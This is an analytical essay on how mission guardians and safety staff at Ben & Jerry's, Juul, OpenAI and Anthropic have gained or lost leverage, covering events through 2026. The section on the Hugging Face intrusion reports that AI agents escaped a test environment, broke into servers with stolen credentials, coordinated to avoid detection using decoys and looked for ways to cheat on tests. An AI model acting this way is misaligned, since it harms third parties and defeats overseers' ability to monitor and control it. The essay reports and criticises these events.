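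On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of another. Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* explains that the agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, though they could still challenge the new rules on who may serve. Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the appointments were improper and that the dispute was about "the heart and soul" of the company. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement and that the company kept its progressive values. *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) reports that by October the founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum.

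### Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians

Critics usually say that mission guardians do too little, gradually giving way because the company needs investors and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. A social mission is too open-ended for anyone to pay guardians according to how well they achieve it, and investors cannot replace them if they go wrong. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

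They find only three firms where guardians with a mission sharply at odds with profit could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch have guardians but no outside investors for them to override. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey depends on the company's profits to run a school, so it has little reason to sacrifice them.

Fried and Reiter count two of the three as failures. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but their attempt led to the sales becoming permanent. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, partly over safety, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have avoided a similar failure because a large enough majority of its shareholders can dissolve the trust that appoints most of its directors. They predict that few firms will copy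 the stronger arrangements.

They do not say that guardians always fail, and they accept that AI companies may need guardians more than ice cream companies do. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Three firms and a missing power

Three cases can show that something is possible but give almost no information about how often it happens. If the three firms were a random sample of all such arrangements, two failures out of three would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere between 9% and 99%. But they are not a random sample. OpenAI had guardians because it began as a charity, and Anthropic's founders designed their trust after the trouble at Ben & Jerry's had started. The count also includes Ben & Jerry's as a failure, although its board worked tolerably for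 two decades and may have saved a factory.

The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim also needs some qualification. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling ice cream in the West Bank under a renewed licence. Their defeat made his position permanent, which is worse from their point of view, but he was already selling there.

A more serious objection is that the directors failed because they had too little power. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to Unilever. Yet they could not control the wording of an announcement on their own company's website, dismiss the chief executive, or stop Unilever from handing the Israeli business to Zinger. When they went to court over how the company was run, the judge ruled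 that most of the claims were not theirs to bring. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

Fried and Reiter say that guardians who harm investors but advance the mission have arguably done their job. By that definition, more power might have turned this failure into a success. If the directors could have enforced their decision, Unilever might have lost just as much money, but the sales would have ended.

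The directors could still start a public fight that would do Unilever a lot of damage, but they could not win it. Unilever therefore had strong reason to end such a fight quickly and prevent another. Safety staff who can embarrass an AI company but not overrule it are in a similar but weaker position, because the company can dismiss them.

The directors may also have chosen an issue that the mission didn't clearly cover. Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission concerned matters such as farming, charity and the environment, and that the company's articles described the mission as nonpartisan. The directors had some basis for their view, since the same articles refer to eliminating injustices in "international communities". But the mission was vague enough that Unilever could claim to be defending it too, which weakened the directors' position.

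### How far the two cases apply to AI

Ben & Jerry's mission had little to do with ice cream. Unilever could make and sell the same flavours whatever the directors said about politics, so the contracts could give the directors control of the mission and Unilever control of the product. An AI company whose purpose is to develop AI safely cannot divide control this way, because its mission concerns which models it trains, how it tests them and when it sells them. The mission's guardians need a say over the main product to be effective. They will probably disagree with investors more often than Ben & Jerry's directors did, and about larger sums.

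Anthropic's guardians may have more public support when they act than Ben & Jerry's directors did. The directors took a position on a conflict that divides their customers, whereas almost nobody wants an AI catastrophe. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would remove the guardians if humanity really were in danger. But guardians and shareholders may disagree about whether humanity is in danger.

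Juul is the closer comparison, because its product was supposed to carry out its mission. Every sale could look like progress towards the end of the cigarette, and so could a $12.8 billion investment from a cigarette company. An AI company that believes it must build the most capable models to make them safe can see its own growth the same way. The best protection against mistaking growth for progress is a measure of the mission that can get worse while revenue rises. Juul had one within a few years, when surveys showed how many teenagers were vaping. An AI company cannot count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, so it would have to rely on a less direct measure, such as how its models behave in tests.

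Juul also faced a regulator that could take its products off the market. The 2022 ban nearly destroyed the company. To stay in business, Juul had to submit more than 110 scientific studies and answer the agency's objections. No American agency has had comparable power over AI models, so staff who want that kind of evidence have to persuade their own managers to produce it.

Rivals took over some of the market that Juul left when it gave up its sweet flavours. Perrone reports that Juul now trails Vuse, an e-cigarette owned by the cigarette company Reynolds American, and that the teenagers who still vape mostly use unauthorised fruit and candy-flavoured disposables from China. AI companies say the same would happen if one of them held back alone. But teenage vaping has fallen overall, so the rivals did not replace everything that Juul stopped selling.

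## OpenAI staff from the 2023 board crisis to the 2026 dismissals

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no product and no shareholders. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and thought this would be easier if they did not need to make money. OpenAI had a board devoted to its mission years before it had a business, whereas Ben & Jerry's was already a famous brand when it got a board to protect its mission.

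In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money, because training large models cost more than donors would give. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive. Jesse Fried, the Harvard scholar who studied Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that nobody ever thought this arrangement was ideal. It was the best OpenAI could do after starting as a charity and then needing funds.

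Staff could also quote an unusually demanding promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company said it would stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. Within days nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees had signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had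 removed him left the board.

Employees have rarely had so much leverage. They asked for something specific, together and in public, and they had other jobs waiting. In the formula used earlier, both the cost of losing them and the chance they would leave were close to their maximum. The company's owners could not have run it without them, and the decision they reversed was not reinstated.

However, the staff's letter demanded Altman's return as chief executive and asked for nothing related to safety, such as a slower launch, a new test or more safety researchers. Safety researchers who signed it gained no more say over the next model than salespeople who did. The episode also weakened the board, the one body that could legally put the mission ahead of profit, because any later board would know that dismissing Altman might cause a mass resignation. Leading researchers who were more concerned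 about safety have since left, as Fried pointed out to Gioino.

Accounts differ on whether the board was defending safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a lawsuit that Musk brought and lost, former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. If the review is right, the staff did not choose Altman over safety. They could hardly have known whether safety was the reason, since the board had not explained its decision when they signed.

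The example of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports a more charitable reading of the staff's motives. He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Somebody worried about safety could have signed to keep hundreds of researchers from moving to Microsoft, where they would have gone on building powerful models at a company with no body charged with protecting a mission.

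Money probably mattered too. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. OpenAI's shares were not traded on a stock exchange, so for many employees this sale was the main chance to turn them into cash. The board's decision put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. But recent recruits with nothing to sell also had reasons to sign the letter, including loyalty, anger at an unexplained decision and pressure from colleagues. Because nearly everybody signed, the signatures are very weak evidence of anyone's reasons.

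Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did not sign. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up that summer to find a way to control AI far more capable than people.

### The promise of a fifth of the computing power

Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team and set a four-year deadline for its work. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models. The promise looked like good evidence that OpenAI was serious, because it named a specific amount and committed chips that the company could otherwise have used for training or for serving customers.

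OpenAI's pledge to give the team a fifth of its computing power was less specific than it looked. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and that the amount tripled every year, reaching 2,700 units by July 2026. A fifth of the original amount would be 20 units, only 0.7% of the 2026 total, while a fifth of the 2026 total would be 540 units. OpenAI also said it would dedicate the computing power over the next four years, so the team might not receive its full share until near the end.

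By most accounts, the team did not get its share under any reading of the commitment. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Leike had resigned days earlier, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question. That August, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts across the entire company. This could be a larger amount, but it is harder to check because a company can count a lot of ordinary work as safety.

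Philip Morris had treated Victor DeNoble in almost the opposite way, paying for his laboratory and then blocking his most important paper. OpenAI let the Superalignment team publish research, so outsiders could judge its quality, but they could not see which experiments the team never ran. Judging safety teams by what they publish, as Conor Barnes proposed, would therefore have missed the main complaint for most of a year.

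After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI broke up their team and moved its members to other groups. It also announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, and said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work, so OpenAI lost a senior researcher to a competitor.

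The safety staff who remained lost senior allies. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports one anonymous former employee's opinion that Aleksander Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power, before OpenAI reassigned him. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on preparing for very capable AI, said limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons for leaving.

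### The price of criticising OpenAI after leaving

OpenAI also used an exit agreement to limit the damage from resignations, which few people outside the company knew about until Vox reported it in May 2024. The agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning its existence to others. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the shares he was risking made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

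These terms reduced the main advantage that a safety mission is supposed to give staff. In the earlier invented example, the mission raised the cost of losing a group of researchers from 10 to 20. If they cannot explain why they left, the cost falls back towards 10. They still believe in the firm and still have only a 0.2 chance of leaving over a disputed decision, so their leverage is:

10 × 0.2 = 2

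This is less than half the 5 they would have had at a firm with no mission. The agreements also misled outsiders, who might have noticed that former staff rarely complained and concluded that they had little to complain about.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. This is a clear case of a specific demand changing a company's policy. Giving up the terms probably cost OpenAI little money, but it let former employees talk, and many have since. The change came from a former employee who accepted a large financial risk and from the press coverage that followed, and nobody is known to have achieved it by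 raising the matter quietly inside the company.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for wider whistleblower protections. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they complained that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. In a letter to Altman published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and asked whether it followed the same rules itself.

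By then OpenAI had already fired Aschenbrenner. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* broke the news that April. Aschenbrenner says he had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with some directors, which annoyed the managers. He says the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. Mowshowitz stresses that this is one side of the story. Two years later, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in similar circumstances.

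### What the 2025 restructuring left in place

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 53*, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it, arguing that it would undermine the organisation's purpose. In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It had been talking to both attorneys general, who could have gone to court.

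This is the most valuable concession OpenAI has made for which critics with a safety motive can claim some credit. Investors would have preferred a company free of the nonprofit. But most of the critics who signed publicly had already left, and the power to intervene came from the attorneys general, who had it only because OpenAI began as a charity. Exxon's scientists had no such authority to turn to, and staff at most AI companies don't either.

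When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint every director. The Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the Foundation. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general, the committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even one that would otherwise meet the company's rules. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

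On paper this committee is a stronger guardian than the board of Ben & Jerry's, which could not block any sale by Unilever. Fried is sceptical, arguing that Altman chose the current directors and that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To intervene as guardians, they would have to overrule a plan they had probably heard and approved as company directors. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, is an exception because he joined only the Foundation's board. Fried also thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if the structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price.

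The committee also has to find out about a danger in time. A power to stop releases is most useful against a model that becomes dangerous once customers have it, and less useful against one that does damage while the company is still testing it. The committee could also demand safeguards for tests, but it would need somebody inside the company to tell it which ones were missing.

A smaller change, to the wording of OpenAI's mission, attracted at least as much attention. In earlier tax filings, OpenAI had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", without the need to make a financial return. The mission is now that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Critics took the removal of "safely" as a sign that the company had changed its priorities. Fried told Gioino that the change was not very consequential, because the attorneys general still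 require the Foundation to attend to safety. He is probably right about the law. The 2018 charter had also stated the mission without "safely", although it says a good deal about safety elsewhere.

Even the old wording, which included "safely", gave staff little help in objecting to a launch. An engineer who cited it would have had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which was the point in dispute. A promise to run a particular test first would have been much more useful. Losing people whose job was to raise such objections may matter more than losing the word. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 the company disbanded the team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and moved its seven members elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

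### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and took information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not notice for several days, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office (2026).

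The agents had set up a message board to coordinate as they looked for security flaws in other companies' systems and for ways to cheat on performance tests. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), in some messages they discussed how to avoid detection, including a plan for some agents to act as decoys. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. This was far from the catastrophe that safety-motivated staff fear most, but it was the kind of behaviour they had been predicting, and it happened at a company that employed people to watch for it.

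Months before the intrusion, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter from 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered the lawmakers' earlier questions in August.

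If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence in OpenAI's history of how much leverage its safety staff have. The request was specific, granting it would have taken some time, and the company refused for a commercial reason. Critics of a company rarely have evidence of what might have happened otherwise, but OpenAI later provided some. It said in late October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it should look for, so the result calls for some caution. Even so, it suggests that what the two employees wanted was possible and might have worked.

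According to the House letter, OpenAI eventually paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, which must have been expensive. But the intrusion and the attention that followed seem to have prompted the pause, after the earlier warning had not been enough. Safety-motivated staff hope to prevent predicted harm before it happens, but OpenAI accepted the cost of better monitoring only afterward, as a firm with no safety mission might also have done.

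### METR as outside investigator

OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that might not be trustworthy. Nolan reports that they had access for six days. Critics said this was too little, and Senator Blumenthal's office cited reporting that OpenAI may have limited the audit. METR published a detailed report in late August. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs. According to his office, he wrote in a follow-up letter that the company had not done so, and that its own answers had revealed poor isolation of the test environment and other security errors.

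An outside investigator can give staff some of the independent support that Exxon's scientists lacked. METR does not work for OpenAI, so if it agrees with an employee's warning, managers cannot as easily dismiss that warning as one person's opinion. But METR depends on the company for access and on employees to locate the relevant records. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation.

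### Three dismissals and three explanations

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two of the company's advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and that their dismissals were frightening colleagues still at the company.

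Korbak had studied how to train language models to behave well and had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was told orally, not in writing, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that nobody had handled such an investigation before and that the company was writing its rules during the work.

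Balesni had been working with people at other companies to get the leading companies to agree not to develop AI models that nobody could monitor. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and a person or another program can read this text for signs of trouble. Developers might give up readable reasoning in newer designs to improve performance. Balesni says he coordinated with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

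Wang's case was different. She had helped to run a programme that sets out the evidence that a model is safe, and the letter credits her with the word "pacing", which staff used in a public letter in July 2026. She said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own in her inbox, and she says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

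All three deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They say the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, though another insider with the same worries might have thought publicity would help.

### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said it was sad about the outcome. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of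 misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the intrusion.

According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. That setting alone is weak evidence of a leak, since people who work on security might also use it to avoid keeping old conversations. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

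The company's general argument is reasonable. An AI laboratory holds information that a hostile government or a competitor could use, and it cannot let each employee decide which parts to share. People who want AI companies to protect their models from theft should want strict rules. Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be sensitive even if the recipient was trustworthy.

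The law probably favours the company too. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, as saying that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. It does not generally protect disclosures to a private group or the press, and Bullock thought it probably shouldn't. He declined to judge the dismissals until more facts came out. This is awkward for AI staff, because a private group such as METR may be the only outsider with the expertise to understand what they have found.

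### What OpenAI has not explained

By the end of October OpenAI had not said publicly what information each researcher shared, who received it, which rule each broke, or whether the three cases were connected. The researchers' accounts describe quite different events, and it would be odd for one investigation to have ended all three jobs in the same week if nothing linked them. The letter mentions a rumour about a board-level memo, which the researchers say nobody at the company raised with them.

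OpenAI and the researchers could both be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because their work had become inconvenient. The most useful evidence would be how the company treats comparable breaches by staff who don't work on safety. The researchers' suspicion would look much stronger if an engineer who shared similar details with a supplier had kept their job, while OpenAI's denial would be easier to believe if it regularly fires people for this. The House Democrats sought part of this evidence when they asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups.

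Nothing like the tobacco companies' internal papers is public for OpenAI, so a confident verdict on its motives would be premature.

The dismissal affects other staff the same way whatever the motive. Korbak says he lost his job over how he did work the company had assigned him. A colleague who hears this and cannot find out where he went wrong has good reason to talk to METR less. OpenAI could reduce that fear without admitting fault by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell outside investigators, as the letter asks.

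The three researchers also had much less bargaining power than the 770 employees. In 2023 the staff could threaten to leave because the company badly wanted to keep them. In 2026 the company acted first, and the researchers could not threaten to resign from jobs they had already lost. OpenAI evidently thought it could do without three monitoring specialists, less than three months after it disclosed a serious monitoring failure. Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand so that others would not be dismissed too. They might have succeeded if enough of them had threatened to leave, but employees unite much more easily behind a popular chief executive before a share sale than behind three people accused of mishandling secrets.

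### The researchers' requests and what followed

Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI meets the letter's requests. The dismissed staff asked the company to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September that independent evaluators would have continuing access much like an employee's. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to keep METR out. They also asked it not to develop models that are harder to monitor, which could be the hardest request to meet, since a design with unreadable reasoning might perform better. OpenAI agreed that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, but that wording would let it wait for its competitors.

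OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would place assessors in a secure area on its site, under rules covering conversations with employees, disputes and the publication of results. Apollo was Balesni's former employer, which he had helped to found in 2023.

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors' access appeared much more restricted than an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations were good choices and was glad the programme existed at all, but agreed that it did not meet the September pledge. He hoped it would be a step towards meeting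 that pledge.

The researchers' letter may have helped keep the programme going, but it is hard to give it much of the credit. OpenAI said on 9 October, the day after the letter appeared, that it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors. Altman had made his pledge after Anthropic made a similar one, and OpenAI presented the November programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Competition and government pressure would explain the programme about as well as anything OpenAI's own safety staff did.

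## Anthropic's safety commitments, military refusal and stock listing

Several of Anthropic's founders were safety-motivated staff at OpenAI. Dario Amodei was its vice-president of research, and some of the six colleagues who left with him had worked on safety or policy. They stopped arguing inside OpenAI, which they did not control, and started their own company in 2021. If a founding mission ever takes priority over money, it should be at Anthropic, because the people who wrote its mission still run the company.

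### Why the founders built what they feared

Anthropic's founders expected somebody to build very powerful AI soon, whether or not they took part. They thought researchers could study its dangers properly only on the most capable models, which cost far more to train than a university can afford. They also hoped that if Anthropic sold good models and took visible precautions, customers, recruits and governments would press its competitors to do the same. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

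There is some evidence that AI companies adopt safety commitments similar to their rivals'. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But it is much easier for rivals to publish a similar document than to make a similar sacrifice, and they may also follow a company that weakens its commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

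The plan also requires Anthropic to remain among the leading AI companies, because nobody has to match a company that is falling behind. Almost anything that helps Anthropic grow can therefore look like part of its mission, as it did at Juul.

### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

In Anthropic's first years, several people who talked with its founders came away believing it would not launch models more capable than its rivals'. Anthropic encouraged that belief. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explained that the company kept some research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and drew most of the attention.

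Holding back Claude was a sacrifice, although the founders could not have known how large it would be. Anthropic did not keep up this restraint. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its peers on most common tests. Supporters who felt misled compared their recollections online, but nobody produced a written promise. Anthropic had promised only to be thoughtful about showing off new capabilities, a standard almost any launch can meet.

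An impression like this shields a company from criticism and can attract donors, early investors and worried recruits, but an employee who objects to a launch cannot quote it. The Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to be different because Anthropic wrote it down.

### The promise to pause

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic had to have a level's safeguards ready when a model became capable enough to reach it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's 2023 explanation that this implicitly required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

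Anthropic changed some details of its safety policy before it changed the principle. In the first version, it promised to define the tests for the fourth level before training models that had reached the third, but it dropped that promise in a later version. In May 2025 the company narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The narrower standard may have been sensible, since a determined insider is very hard to stop, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had changed the rule to suit the launch.

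The larger change, version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update so far. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stricter requirements are now in the second group.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back |
|---|---|
| 2023 announcement | It would pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up |
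| Version 2.2, May 2025 | It would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay if it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

The 2025 wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the commitments that depend on competitors in their own appendix.

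The new condition is weak because it applies only when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the condition will seldom apply. Anthropic's competitors could all adopt the same wording in good faith, and none of the companies would have to stop while the race was close.

Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust that appoints most of its members. Version 3.0 did not need approval from anyone outside the company, and Time reported that Amodei and the board approved it unanimously.

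### Retreat or honesty

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open. To explain the change, the company said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that the government had shown little interest in regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

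These reasons are respectable, but most were foreseeable in 2023. The founders started the company because they expected others to race, and a promise to pause is most useful when rivals do not pause, so it is odd that racing competitors made their main promise impractical.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He gives the company some credit for admitting this openly, which he much prefers to it quietly breaking its promises later.

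Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied in the comments that employees had never described the commitment to him as conditional on other companies, and had instead talked about revising the policy as they learned more.

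Karnofsky's case complicates the usual story about insiders, because he was motivated by safety and used his leverage to remove the promise many outsiders valued most. He had spent years funding work on AI risk before joining Anthropic, and he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He had leverage as defined here, since the company probably would have decided differently, or later, without him. But he is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his influence is a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher could achieve.

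The new policy gives ordinary researchers less leverage over the company. Under version 2.2, an engineer could say that the company had to wait because a required safeguard was missing. Version 3.0 instead requires published risk reports, a list of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review. An engineer can now point out that a report omits something important, which may embarrass the company into fixing the problem but doesn't oblige it to stop.

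### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On the day Anthropic published the looser policy, Amodei met the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already running on classified military networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

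Hegseth gave the company until the evening of 27 February, and Amodei refused the day before. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. He did not object to military work in general or rule out autonomous weapons permanently.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally uses that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and had not publicly applied it to an American company before. The label threatened much more than one contract, because military contractors might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

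Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the order to agencies and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could sell to other agencies. Neither preliminary ruling settled whether the designation was lawful.

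The feared collapse in sales did not happen. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The whole Pentagon contract equalled about 0.6% of that. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the refusal. In the earlier invented example, good publicity made a sacrifice weaker evidence of sincerity. But Amodei could not have counted on the publicity when he refused, and he risked a quarrel with a government that had threatened to use emergency powers against his company. The refusal is still among the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a large commercial risk for a principle.

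### Whether staff caused the refusal

No public evidence shows that Anthropic's employees had to persuade their leaders to refuse the military. The company's rules for customers had restricted surveillance and weapons for some time, and Amodei had warned about both uses in a January essay. He would probably have refused even if no employee had spoken up.

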